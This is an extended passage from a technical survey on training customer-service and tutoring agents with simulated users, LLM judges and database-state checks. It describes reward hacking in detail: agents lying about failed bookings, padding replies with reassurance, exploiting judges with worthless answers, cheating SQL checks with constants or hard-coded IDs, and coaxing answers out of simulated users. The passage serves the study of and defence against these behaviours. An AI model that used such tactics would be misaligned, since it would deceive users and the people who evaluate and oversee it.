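A well-informed judge can also be too strict. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) gives examples in which GPT-6 Sol rejected retail conversations that had passed the database check. The judge accepted that the agent had done what the customer asked, but failed it for writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which the shop's policy forbids. Whether these rejections are errors depends on how much the developer cares about the policy. Used as rewards, the judge's verdicts would teach the agent to follow the rule, possibly at the expense of finishing the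 task.

### Which model does the judging

If the judge and the simulated user share a base model, they probably share weaknesses. Separate prompts can give them different information, but a reassuring phrase that affects one is likely to affect the other in the same way. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a benchmark for conversation, requires the simulated user, the judge and the agent under test to come from different model families. Yet in its main experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro is both the simulated user and the judge. The benchmark relies on separate prompts and a second round of scoring by DeepSeek-V4-Pro to limit the resulting bias.

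Judges also tend to favour agents from their own model family. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), which simulates customer complaints, all four judges gave their largest advantage to agents from their own family, though GPT-5's bias was much smaller than the others'. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found the same preference in medical conversations. It tested eight models on conversations of two, four, six and eight turns. All 32 estimates of the preference were positive, and conversation length had no consistent effect.

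This matters less for training than for ranking models. Every rollout in a GRPO group comes from the same agent, so subtracting the group's mean removes any fixed bonus. But the judge's preference for particular wording doesn't cancel out, because some rollouts use more of that wording than others, and training would gradually make the agent write more like the judge.

These effects are hard to measure by swapping the judge alone because, as *Claw-Eval* (2026) points out, the old simulated user has already shaped the transcripts. The benchmark therefore replaced both the user and the judge and ran the conversations again. With GPT-5.4 in both roles, the GPT-5.4 agent trailed the leading Claude agent by 2.6 points, compared with 7.9 points when Claude or Gemini filled both. The Gemini agent had no such advantage with its own model. It trailed the Claude agent by 5.3 points with Gemini in both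 roles and by 2.6 with Claude in both. The choice of model also changed the overall level of the scores, with the Gemini agent scoring 65.8% when Claude filled both roles and 34.2% when GPT-5.4 did.

### How CollabLLM scores a reply by what follows it

A judge can score single replies or whole conversations, and both options have the same drawbacks as when a simulated user gives the ratings. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compromises between the two by simulating the conversation that follows each reply.

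When the agent proposes a reply $m_j$ at turn $j$, the program continues the conversation from there three times, for up to two more turns each. GPT-4o-mini plays the user. The program scores each of the three resulting conversations and averages the scores:

$$\text{MR}(m_j) \approx \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} R^*\big(t_{1:j}\cup t_j^{(k)} \mid g\big).$$

Here $t_{1:j}$ is the conversation up to and including the reply, $t_j^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th simulated continuation, and $g$ is the user's goal. Wu and colleagues call the result a multiturn-aware reward. The score for each conversation $t$ has three terms:

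$$R^*(t\mid g) = S\big(\text{Extract}(t),\,y_g\big)\;-\;\min\big[\lambda\cdot\text{TokenCount}(t),\,1\big]\;+\;R_{\text{LLM}}(t).$$

The first term extracts the finished work and compares it with a reference $y_g$. For document writing, the comparison uses BLEU, which counts the word sequences that the text shares with the original article. For code, the score is the share of tests passed, and for mathematics, a language model checks the answer against the correct one. The second term penalizes length. For code and mathematics, $\lambda = 0.0005$, so the penalty stops growing at 2,000 tokens.

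The third term is a judge's rating of how interactive the agent was, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The judge's prompt includes the correct answer, and the judge scores accuracy separately, with instructions not to let either score influence the other. The highest interactivity score is for an assistant that is very engaging and asks all the relevant questions.

The simulated user ends the conversation when it decides it is satisfied, but neither its satisfaction nor its stop signal is part of the reward. The agent's wording can influence only the third term, so assuring the user that the code works does not change the test results in the first.

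#### Results in simulation

The agent was Llama-3.1-8B. The best version overall learned through direct preference optimization (DPO) from pairs of replies, one with a higher multiturn-aware reward than the other. The table compares it with the untrained model, with and without a prompt to ask questions. All scores are out of 100.

| Agent | Documents: BLEU / interactivity | Code: tests passed / interactivity | Mathematics: correct / interactivity |
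|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 / 46.0 | 9.3 / 22.0 | 11.0 / 44.0 |
| Untrained, prompted to ask | 35.0 / 62.0 | 11.0 / 33.7 | 12.5 / 46.0 |
| Trained with online DPO | 36.8 / 92.0 | 13.0 / 52.0 | 16.5 / 60.0 |

The trained agent did better work, but it improved most in interactivity, the quality the judge had rewarded. On documents, BLEU rose by 4.6 points and interactivity by 46. If the reward formula uses a scale from 0 to 1 for both, as it seems to, the gain in interactivity added ten times as much reward.

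The agent may have learned to ask too many questions. Wu and colleagues took the version trained on coding and tested it with clear and ambiguous questions about short stories. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the untrained model. But it also failed to answer directly on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. Its average accuracy across the two kinds of question still rose from 53% to 63%.

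The simulated continuations seem to help. In one coding example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. A judge of immediate helpfulness gave the higher score to a program that looked complete but also deleted words the user wanted to keep. The multiturn-aware reward was higher for a reply that asked about the user's requirements, because that reply led to a correct program in the simulated continuations. Simulating more turns generally improved the results, but Wu and colleagues settled on two to limit the computation.

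#### The study with 201 people

Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Each person worked for at least eight turns with one of the three assistants, without knowing which. The trained agent increased satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the untrained model. Its users also spent 15.6% less time than users of the prompted version, which often asked unnecessary questions. Of the people who used the trained agent, 56.9% rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39.3% for the untrained model. Some complained that the trained agent asked for information they had already given.

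This is good evidence that the training helped with people, not only with GPT-4o-mini. Most of the measures are still users' approval, but these users could see the work they were rating, unlike the airline's customers. The time saved doesn't depend on opinion. The study can't show whether the judge was necessary, because nobody tested an agent trained on the simulated user's own satisfaction.

### Simulated users that write a private evaluation

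Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, made that comparison. They had two objections to separate judges. A judge needs an extra model call after every reply, and its opinion as an outsider may differ from the user's own. They therefore trained simulated users to write a private evaluation, which they call a latent evaluation state, before each message. It has five parts:

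- a first-person thought about whether the reply met the user's expectations
- whether the agent followed the instructions (yes, no or partially)
- a rating from 1 to 5
- a reaction, which is critique, praise or neutral
- a summary of the feedback in two to five words, left empty if the reaction is neutral

The private part can record dissatisfaction that the message doesn't express. In one of the examples used for labelling, a user asks for an awk script and gets one that uses a different tool. The user writes that it works and moves on to another question. The evaluation contains a rating of 3 and a comment that the agent only partially followed the instruction, while the reaction is neutral.

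#### The training data

The conversations came from WildChat, a collection of one million logs of people using ChatGPT. Naous and colleagues removed toxic, non-English and repetitive material, which left 135,901 conversations. The users had never rated anything, so Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all 238,636 evaluations. It labelled 14.15% of the reactions as critique, 1.26% as praise and the rest as neutral. Praise is much rarer here than with prompted simulated users.

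Gemini read each person's next message before inferring what they had thought, so its labels partly reflect real reactions. The simulated user has to write its evaluation before its message. The researchers trained Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters on the labelled data.

The labelling prompt restricts the thoughts to faults that a normal person could notice at a glance, such as a missing bullet list. This is sensible for a realistic user, but it's a serious weakness in a source of reward, because the thoughts aren't supposed to criticise a false statement that nobody could check by looking at the reply.

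The trained simulated users were also more forgiving than real ones. When real users had criticised the agent, the 4B model did so only 55% of the time, compared with 59% for the same model trained without private evaluations and 42% for a prompted model.

#### Agreement with people's ratings

A better test of the ratings used SimulatorArena, a set of 909 conversations in which people worked on documents or mathematics with an assistant and rated it. Naous and colleagues averaged the simulated user's ratings over each conversation and computed the rank correlation between these averages and the people's ratings. The correlation was 0.384 for the trained 4B model and 0.244 for the prompted one.

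The improvement came mostly from documents, where the correlation rose from 0.073 to 0.273. For mathematics, it rose from 0.378 to 0.440, a difference that could be due to chance. The advantage was also smaller at 27 billion parameters, where the trained model scored 0.383 and the prompted one 0.343, a difference that isn't significant either. Even 0.384 is a modest correlation, accounting for about 15% of the variation in how people ranked the conversations.

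#### The simulated user's rating against an external judge

The reinforcement learning used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the agent, with eight rollouts per task. Each training conversation began with a real user's first message and lasted three turns. Either the simulated user or a judge, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, rated the turns, and the agent's reward was the average rating.

The final test was WildBench, a set of 1,024 real requests, each with a checklist of 10 to 12 requirements. Naous and colleagues followed a testing procedure from *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026). The agent wrote one response to each request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged which requirements the response met.

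| Simulated user (4B) | Source of the reward | Requirements met | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (agent before training) | None | 28.78% ± 0.17 | None |
| Prompted | Judge | 39.79% ± 0.70 | 5.26 × 10¹⁹ |
| Prompted | Own rating | 40.52% ± 0.24 | 2.10 × 10¹⁹ |
| Trained without evaluations | Judge | 40.59% ± 0.19 | 5.29 × 10¹⁹ |
| Trained with evaluations | Judge | 41.08% ± 0.97 | 5.48 × 10¹⁹ |
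| Trained with evaluations | Own rating | 41.44% ± 0.63 | 2.45 × 10¹⁹ |

All five set-ups improved the agent by at least 11 points, and the choice among them made little difference. Agents trained on the simulated user's own rating scored higher than those trained on the judge's, by 0.36 points with the trained user and 0.73 with the prompted user, but both gaps are within about one standard deviation. The standard deviations come from sampling each finished agent's answers three times, so they leave out the variation between training runs, which could be larger.

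The saving in compute is much clearer. With the trained user, the separate judge required 2.24 times as many operations. Agents trained with a smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, scored only 32.5% with the prompted user and 34.8% with the trained one. However, the prompted 4B Gemma model gave usable ratings while playing the user, and it might have worked just as well if used as a separate judge, with much less compute than the 14B model. Without that test, it's unclear how much of the saving comes from combining the two jobs and how much from using a smaller, better-suited model.

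#### How far the comparison goes

The experiment shows that a simulated user's own ratings can train a small assistant about as well as a separate judge on short, everyday requests. It provides little evidence about whether either reward is safe. The judge scored each reply using only the conversation so far, without tool records, so it lacked the information that would justify using a separate judge. In most WildChat requests, the user can also see immediately whether they got what they asked for, such as three bullet points. Under these conditions, one would expect the two rewards to perform similarly.

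The final test has limits too. It used single responses, so it didn't measure how the agents handled a conversation. Gemini 3.1 Pro both graded the test and labelled the data for the trained simulated user, which may have favoured agents trained with that user. No test checked for deception, flattery or other reward hacking, or followed the agents through longer training. The rise in rewards during training in both designs doesn't rule out reward hacking, because rewards would also rise if the agent were learning to mislead the scorer, as the booking example shows.

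### How agents game judges during training

Longer training against a scorer outside the conversation does produce reward hacking. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling agent to write the next reply in a conversation with a patient. They scored its replies with a reward model, which is a scorer trained on people's preferences, in this case those of clinical psychologists. The agent's reward kept rising, but its score on MindEval, an outside benchmark of such conversations, peaked at 3.69 and had fallen to 3.37 by step 200. By then, about 60% of its replies to new prompts began with "Okay".

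Baldo and colleagues also tried training over several turns with a simulated user, but this did not prevent the hacking. To remedy this, they had a language model read 32 training conversations every five steps and describe any bad habit that the reward model seemed to favour. A judge then deducted 0.5 from the reward for each such habit it found in a reply, which raised the final MindEval score to 3.80. The method's weakness is that it cannot penalise a habit until the habit has appeared in the training conversations. The habit of starting replies with "Okay" spread just as it had without penalties until a penalty explicitly covered it.

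Fixing one trick at a time can also produce new ones. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, the model scored by a small judge also learned to ask unnecessary questions, repeat recent turns word for word and offer several alternative replies in brackets. Filters and a reward for suitable length stopped some of these tricks but led to others. All of the tricks worked less well on Claude 4.5 Opus, a much stronger model. *RLSR* (2025) similarly found that agents quickly fooled small judges on formal reasoning tasks, while GPT-4o resisted.

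A stronger judge is probably worth paying for, but the test with Claude 4.5 Opus is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the agent had never trained against that model and so had no chance to learn how to exploit it.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a way to predict which flaw an agent will exploit first. They trained a small model on mathematics problems with a language-model judge as the only reward, after planting 14 kinds of worthless answer in its earlier training. One was a lone bracket, and another consisted of the words "Thought process:". For each kind, they multiplied how often the agent produced it by how often the judge accepted it:

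$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR}.$$

$N$ is the number of responses per update, $\hat p$ is the share of them that contain the worthless answer, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the kind of worthless answer with the highest exposure took hold first. The false-positive rate alone predicted which kind would be first in only six of those runs.

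A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether agents would exploit it. One judge graded 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly and another 93.3%, but on hard problems agents exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in only one. The more accurate judge accepted the lone bracket on 63% of problems, and the other accepted it on 13%.

These were single answers to mathematics problems, so the result may not carry over to conversations, but the same calculation can be tried on them. Suppose that in a batch of 128 airline conversations, 30% of bookings fail, the agent lies about 2% of the failures, and the judge accepts 90% of the lies. Each update then rewards about 0.7 lies. Suppose the agent also pads 40% of its conversations with reassurance, and the padding leads the judge to pass a bad conversation in only 5% of those cases. Each update then rewards about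 2.6 of them. The agent would probably learn to pad first, even though the judge rarely rewards it. Lyu and colleagues also saw answers that the judge accepted more often take over later, so lying could become common after padding.

Checklists narrow what the judge looks for, but agents can exploit them too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* cites earlier work in which models fooled the checker by writing long evaluations of their own answers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), models trained for clinical consultation covered more of the checklist's points, but their answers got worse by physicians' criteria. When judging without a checklist, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answers in about two-thirds of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna chose them in nearly all.

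That study also shows why the model that tests an agent should come from a different family than the model that rewarded it. A judge from the reward model's family detected the decline but understated it. The share of the physicians' criteria on which this judge passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed rose from about a quarter before training to nearly half afterward.

People can catch some of what the judges miss. *Doctor-R1* (2025) trains an agent on consultations with simulated patients. A judge scores eight separate qualities, and penalties can override a good score. The developers also read about 50 of the highest-scoring conversations every day and adjusted the penalties based on what they found. These are the right conversations to check because GRPO reinforces them.

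Human ratings can also show how far to trust a judge. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) trains models in environments with gameable users and uses judges for both the reward and the harm scores. Its three authors rated 150 responses from 11 models without knowing the model, the training step or the judge's score. The harm judge ranked the responses about as consistently as the authors did, with an average rank correlation of 0.83 against 0.82, but in two of the three environments its harm ratings were lower on average than theirs. The authors therefore use the judge to follow changes in harm during training and don't rely on the absolute level of its scores.

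## Checking the result against ground truth, and what can still be exploited

A ground-truth check avoids the judge's main weakness because it doesn't rely on the agent's account of what happened. Its drawback is that every training task needs its own record of how the database should look at the end.

### How LOGIGEN builds a task and its check

*LOGIGEN*, from Baidu and Tsinghua University, automates this preparation with language models. One model turns a short description of a business, such as a corporate travel desk, into a written policy and a database that enforces it. The database contains triggers, small programs that run whenever the agent tries to change a row. In the travel example, one trigger rejects a fourth flight booking on the same trip, and another rejects a business-class ticket for anyone below director level. The agent gets an error message that names the broken rule.

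Another model fills the database with customers and bookings. It sets the starting state close to a limit, for instance with two of the three permitted flights already booked, and adds distractors (options that look right but don't meet the customer's needs). Two more roles, a client with a wish and a consultant with access to the tools, then work through the task until they find a series of actions that the database accepts. The state those actions produce becomes the target, so every task has at least one solution.

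The last step rewrites the client's side of the conversation as instructions for the simulated user and removes tool names and internal ID numbers. The target state goes only to the scoring code. *LOGIGEN* produced about 20,000 tasks this way in more than 2,000 databases.

### Scoring a task with four row differences

The check counts the rows in which two database states $a$ and $b$ differ:

$$\text{DIFF}(a,b)=\sum_{T}\big|\text{rows}(T,a)\,\triangle\,\text{rows}(T,b)\big|.$$

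The sum runs over all tables $T$, and $\triangle$ gives the rows that appear in only one of the two states. The count leaves out timestamps and automatically generated IDs, so the agent can work in a different order from the one that produced the target. The final reward is 1 if the difference between the final state and the target is zero, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose moving the Boston flight requires changing the reservation and adding two rows, one for the 80-dollar charge and one in the booking history. Each of these two rows counts as one difference. The changed reservation counts as two, because the Tuesday row must be removed and a Thursday row added. The starting state is therefore $\Delta_0 = 4$ rows from the target.

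A reward of 0 or 1 at the end says nothing about which steps helped. *LOGIGEN* therefore also computes a progress score after each step $t$, where $s_t$ is the current state and $s^*$ the target:

$$P_t = 1-\frac{\min\big(\text{DIFF}(s_t,s^*),\,\Delta_0\big)}{\Delta_0+\epsilon}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. The step reward is normally the change in progress, $P_t - P_{t-1}$. If the agent tries something the database rejects, the state doesn't change and the step reward is a penalty, $-\lambda$, instead.

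| Agent's action | Rows that differ | Progress | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 4 | 0 | |
| Moves the reservation to Thursday | 2 | 0.50 | +0.50 |
| Records a charge of 140 dollars | 3 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Corrects the charge to 80 dollars | 1 | 0.75 | +0.50 |
| Tries to book a class that the policy forbids | 1 | 0.75 | $-\lambda$ |
| Adds the row to the booking history | 0 | 1 | +0.25 |

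If the conversation had ended one step sooner, the final reward would have been 0 despite a progress score of 0.75.

The progress score misses some mistakes that the final check catches. If the agent's first action moved the flight to Wednesday, four rows would still differ and the step reward would be 0, the same as for looking up a price. An unwanted extra booking at the start would raise the count to five, but the formula caps it at four, so that mistake wouldn't be penalized either.

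#### How the step rewards enter the update

*LOGIGEN* uses a modified GRPO. It computes each rollout's advantage from the final rewards in its group as usual, then adds any negative step reward to the advantage of that step. Steps that make progress get no bonus, since they may still not have been the best ones available.

If two rollouts in a group of eight succeed, each of the two has an advantage of +1.73. When the agent records the wrong charge in one of them, the tokens of that step get an advantage of 1.73 − 0.25 = 1.48. Training therefore still reinforces the mistake, though a little less than the steps around it. It also reinforces the forbidden booking unless $\lambda$ is larger than 1.73.

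When every rollout in a group fails, their rewards differ only by the penalties for missteps. An agent that completes three quarters of the task gets no credit for that progress, while one that does nothing avoids every penalty. This is another reason to train on example conversations first.

Training with these penalties gave higher rewards and better test results than ordinary GRPO. The advantage was clear for an agent with 8 billion parameters and small for one with 32 billion.

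### What the reward added to supervised training

Qwen3-32B solved 40.7% of the tasks in τ²-bench before training and 79.5% afterwards, but reinforcement learning accounts for less than half of this gain. The model first learned to imitate about 3,000 conversations by a stronger model, and this alone raised its score to 62.7%.

| Training | 8B agent | 32B agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8% | 40.7% |
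| Supervised, about 3,000 conversations | 53.5% | 62.7% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 71.8% | 79.5% |
| Supervised only, 20,000 conversations | 72.1% | 77.5% |

For the 32B agent, the cold start added 22.0 points and reinforcement learning added 16.8. The cold start helped most on telecom tasks, where the agent's score rose from 26.9% to 71.9%. Reinforcement learning helped more evenly, with gains of 14 to 20 points in each of the three domains.

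In the last row of the table, imitating all 20,000 conversations did almost as well as reinforcement learning for the 32B agent and slightly better for the 8B one, which makes the case for reinforcement learning look even weaker. The check was still useful in both kinds of training, because *LOGIGEN* kept an example conversation only if it ended in the target state. Someone with a strong model to imitate could get most of the benefit by using the check as a filter. The results don't include an agent trained with both full supervised training and reinforcement learning.

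An agent with a high average score can also be unreliable. The supervised 32B agent solved 81.6% of retail tasks in a single attempt, but only 56.1% in all four attempts.

#### τ-bench and MUA-RL

τ-bench introduced the idea of scoring a conversation by its final database state. People wrote its tasks, and much of its policy is text that the agent has to follow on its own. *LOGIGEN* moves the policy into database triggers and generates enough tasks for training.

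An earlier method, MUA-RL (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), also trained agents with a final-state reward. According to *LOGIGEN*, MUA-RL's experiments found that this worked better than rewarding agents for following prescribed steps. MUA-RL's 32B agent scored 47.0% on τ²-bench, far below the *LOGIGEN* agent's 79.5%, but the scores aren't directly comparable because GPT-4.1 played the customer in MUA-RL's test, while DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing for the *LOGIGEN* agent. The gap is about 18 points in retail, 19 in airline and 60 in telecom. Since both methods reward the final state, the training tasks and the cold start probably explain more of the difference than the reward does.

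### What a database check leaves out

When the booking tool fails in every rollout of a group, a database check gives all of them 0, so a false claim loses the advantage it had when the simulated user's approval was the reward. Talking the customer out of booking, the tactic that got past the judge in Williams and colleagues' experiment, also scores 0.

The database check doesn't reward honesty either. In a group where some bookings succeed, honest reports of failure and false claims of success get the same negative advantage. If the untrained agent already lies about some of its failures, the check won't train it to stop. In Advani's collection, the database check scored false claims and honest failures alike. Fixing this requires a separate reward for reporting a failure truthfully.

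The check can also reward a lie. If the airline's policy forbids the change that the customer wants, the correct final state is the starting state, so an agent that does nothing and says the change went through scores 1, the same as an agent that explains the rule. Lying might even be safer, because a customer who believes the change was made will stop asking, while one who hears a refusal may keep pressing until the agent breaks the rule. Triggers would remove that risk by rejecting the forbidden change, but the lie would still earn full reward.

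Triggers can't enforce rules about the conversation. The policy for the corporate travel desk requires the agent to verify the customer's identity and get an explicit yes before booking anything. The triggers check that the employee exists and has an active account, but they can't check whether the person in the conversation is that employee or ever said yes. An agent that guesses what the customer wants and books it without asking gets the same reward as one that follows the procedure. The database also doesn't record rudeness or unnecessary questions.

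The check also requires the simulated user's instructions to lead to a single final state. If the user is equally happy with either of two $80 flights, an agent that picks the one missing from the target state scores 0 even though it did the task correctly.

### Checks that accept wrong answers

A check written in code can be wrong even about the thing it measures. *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* (Rai, Singh and Aggarwal, 2026) studies agents that turn questions into SQL database queries. An agent usually earns its reward when its query returns the same result as a reference query on one database. There is no simulated user, so any error in the reward comes from the check alone.

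In one example, the question was how many different customers had bought a grocery product in 2025, but the agent's query counted orders. In the database used for scoring, each of those customers had placed one order, so both counts came to 10 and the wrong query earned full reward. On another copy of the database, where two customers had placed five orders between them, the correct answer was 12 and the agent's query returned 15.

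To measure how often this happens, Rai and colleagues wrote 1,814 queries with realistic mistakes and 2,839 deliberate cheats for 1,302 questions. Some cheats returned the known answer as a constant, some selected the right rows by their ID numbers, and the rest returned nothing. The usual check gave full reward to 29.5% of the mistaken queries and 54.1% of the cheats, including every cheat that returned a constant or selected rows by ID.

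They then ran each query on a few hidden copies of the database as well. Each copy had been altered, for example by adding customers or cancelled orders. The strict form of their reward is

$$R = \prod_{k=0}^{K} C_k,$$

where $C_k$ is 1 if the query matches the reference on copy $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $k=0$ is the original. A single mismatch therefore brings the reward to 0. This cut the share of accepted mistakes to 16.8% and of accepted cheats to 1.9%, without rejecting any of 2,847 correct queries. A larger database was no substitute. One with as many customers as the original and two copies together let through only 7.8% of the mistakes, but it still paid for every constant and every hard-coded ID.

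Rai and colleagues also found the problem outside their own data. A reward in AgentTune, a public training toolkit, gave credit for a meaningless query followed by the answer "yes" on all 314 questions whose answer was yes. The maintainers have since fixed it.

#### A better check and no better agent

The stricter reward didn't produce a better agent. Rai and colleagues used GRPO to train a 3.35-billion-parameter model three times with the usual reward and three times with a milder version of the stricter one, which scores by the share of hidden copies that match. On new questions, the agents trained with the usual reward gave fully correct queries 11.7% of the time, compared with 8.4% for those trained with hidden copies and 9.4% for the starting model.

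This doesn't show that the better check did harm. The three pairs of runs differed by −3.7, +1.2 and −7.2 points, so a single pair could have suggested either conclusion, and the 95% interval for the average, −13.7 to +7.3, includes zero. On Spider, a public set of questions, the agents trained with hidden copies did 1.6 points better, which is also well within the noise.

A likely reason for the null result is that the two rewards disagreed on only 5% to 7% of rollouts. The agent rarely wrote wrong queries that the usual check accepts, so the stricter check had little to correct. This fits what Lyu and colleagues found, that the danger from a judge's error depends on how often the agent gives it a chance to occur.

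On a small set of hard questions, the usual check had many more chances to pass a wrong answer. During training with the usual reward, the share of rollouts that matched on the original database but failed on a hidden copy rose from 59% to 73%. It stayed at about 53% with the stricter reward, but final accuracy was no better. There was only one run of each kind, so the rise is suggestive at best.

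In a further trial, Rai and colleagues left a table of saved answers in the database and taught the agent to look at it occasionally. Of the 60 rollouts in which the agent did so, 39 earned the usual reward. But the share of rollouts in which it looked fell from 10% to under 2% during training, because ordinary queries earned more on average. An agent is unlikely to adopt a loophole that earns less reward than doing the task, but it would gain more from one on tasks it can't solve.

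The equivalent fault in customer service is a task the agent can get right by luck. If only one flight leaves on Thursday, an agent that never asks about the customer's price limit will still book the correct one. The distractors in *LOGIGEN* should make such lucky successes less common, because they make an agent that skips the question more likely to fail.

### Exploiting the simulated user when the reward is sound

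Even with a perfect check, the agent still trains with a simulated user. It can't gain anything from the simulated user's approval, but it can learn ways of getting information from it that wouldn't work on any other user. The bound that Wang, Yuan and colleagues proved covers this error.

In the Boston example, the agent is supposed to find out about the 100-dollar limit and choose a flight accordingly. It could instead describe both flights and ask which one fits the customer's instructions. The simulated user, a cooperative language model with those instructions in its prompt, may well reply that only the 80-dollar flight does. The agent then books that flight, the check correctly gives a reward of 1, and training reinforces asking the question.

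*LOGIGEN* ran the sampling temperature experiment mentioned in the discussion of RLVER. It trained two copies of a 32B Qwen model, without a cold start, on a subset of the tasks, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulated user. The simulated user ran at a temperature of 0.1 for one copy and 1.0 for the other. The reward was the database check, so the result can't be due to the simulated user's approval.

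The agent trained at 0.1 earned higher rewards, but its retail score with GPT-4.1 as the customer peaked around steps 600 to 700 and then fell sharply. The agent trained at 1.0 eventually overtook it. The score did not decline when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in the test, so a developer who tested only with the training simulator would have missed the problem and kept the worse agent.

*LOGIGEN* attributes the decline to the agent learning phrases that reliably get hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2. That is plausible, but the evidence is score curves, with no count of hints. Ordinary overfitting could produce similar curves, because a predictable user gives the agent less varied conversations to learn from. Counting how often each simulated user volunteers details the agent didn't ask for would help separate the two explanations. Either way, the higher training reward was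 misleading, even though every reward was computed correctly.

The main *LOGIGEN* agents were trained at a temperature of 1.0, so they should be less affected. But their 79.5% also comes from tests with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, and there is no matching figure with another model in that role. *LOGIGEN*'s suggestions for future work include using several models as the simulated user, giving them varied personas, and having them interrupt or behave imperfectly.

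### Simulated users who know the answer

Hints are a bigger problem when the simulated user has the reference answer, as in the design that Wang, Yuan and colleagues tested on two tasks. In one, the agent tutors a simulated student through a hard mathematics problem, and the reward is 1 if its final answer matches the reference, as judged by a language model. In the other, the agent helps a user revise a document, and the reward is the BLEU score against a reference version. The agent was Gemma-3-4B-IT, the simulated user was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the conversations had up to seven rounds.

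According to Wang, Yuan and colleagues, prompted users gave away the answer and tended to accept wrong ones, though the paper gives no rates for either fault. With a ground-truth reward, a leaked answer raises the agent's score because the agent can repeat it, while accepting a wrong answer probably lowers the score because the conversation ends before the error is corrected. Neither fault prepares the agent for real students, who don't know the answer and may take a while to see a mistake.

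To address this, they fine-tune the simulated user on human conversations before training the agent. The table shows how the agents performed afterwards, with the spread over three runs.

| Agent | Document editing (BLEU) | Mathematics (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 ± 1.5 | 82.3% ± 0.6 |
| Trained on fixed transcripts | 33.8 ± 1.8 | 85.0% ± 0.0 |
| Trained with a prompted user | 26.1 ± 1.2 | 89.3% ± 3.4 |
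| Trained with a fine-tuned user | 34.6 ± 1.0 | 91.5% ± 1.3 |

The editing result is the more important one. Training with the prompted user lowered the agent's score by 6 points and increased its output from 2,500 tokens per conversation to about 4,000. Since the reward compared the document with the reference, a lenient user can't have inflated it. Most likely the agent picked up habits that suited the prompted user but failed with the different model that played the user in the test. With the fine-tuned user, the score was 8.5 points higher and the agent wrote about 2,300 tokens per conversation. In mathematics, the fine-tuned user added only 2.2 points, less than the variation between runs with the prompted user.

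#### Where the fine-tuning data came from

The abstract and method describe the simulated user's training data as human conversations. According to the appendix, however, the data consist of 1,860 mathematics conversations and 16,028 editing conversations in which a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, played the user. The experiments therefore don't test whether imitating people helps.

Qwen3-235B also played the user in the final test and judged the mathematics answers. Wang, Yuan and colleagues call this test independent of the training simulator. That is true for the prompted user, but the fine-tuned user had learned to imitate Qwen3-235B, so part of the gain could come from the agent practising with a small imitation of the model used to test it. The comparison still shows that the choice of simulated user can determine whether training helps or harms under a ground-truth reward. It provides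 little evidence of how the agents would do with people.

The examiner knew the reference answers too, and one published test conversation shows how hard it is to keep such knowledge out of the dialogue. The problem asks for the sum of four terms, which is 10/9. When the untrained tutor claims that one term is undefined, the student replies that it equals 1/9. A sharp student might say this, but it also gives the tutor much of the solution.

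### Keeping the answer from leaking

*BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well simulated users withhold such information. The benchmark tests agents that write SQL queries from ambiguous user requests. The simulated user needs access to the correct query to explain what it meant, so the agent can take a shortcut by asking for the query.

In one study, researchers collected 2,100 questions that an agent might ask and had experts label how the user should respond to each. Some questions, such as a request for the solution, should not be answered. Ordinary prompted simulators responded to these inappropriately in up to 67.4% of cases, depending on the model. Another language model judged the responses, so the exact rates depend on its accuracy.

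Huo and colleagues reduced the failure rate to as little as 2.7% by splitting the reply into two steps. A model first sorts the agent's question into one of three classes:

- questions about an ambiguity that the annotators planted, for which they had marked the relevant piece of the correct query
- other reasonable questions, for which the program looks up the relevant piece itself
- inappropriate questions, which the simulated user must refuse

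A model then writes the reply according to that classification. The correct query is still in its input, so the refusal depends on the model following the instruction. When the task allows it, the design in *UserRL*'s IntentionGym is safer, because the call that writes the reply never receives the hidden list. *LOGIGEN* also withholds the target state from the simulated user, though the user's instructions contain enough detail to give useful hints.

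The two-step user also produced a ranking of agents closer to the ranking with human users. Human experts took the simulator's place on 100 tasks with seven agents. The agents' success rates with the experts had a correlation of 0.84 with their success rates with the two-step user, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary version of the same model. With only seven agents, that difference could easily be chance.

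BIRD-INTERACT is a test, and nobody trained an agent against its simulated user. Even rare leaks would matter far more in training. If an agent asks for the solution once in each of a group of eight rollouts, and the user reveals it 2.7% of the time, at least one rollout gets the solution about 20% of the time. On a task that the agent otherwise fails, that rollout would receive a large positive advantage, and the agent would soon ask more often and in more varied ways.

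### Training the simulated user for a different goal

Training a simulated user to resist hints requires a careful choice of reward. If it were rewarded for the agent's success, it would learn to be easy to serve, which is the risk in *SimRec*'s self-play mode, but rewarding it for the agent's failure could teach it to make impossible demands.

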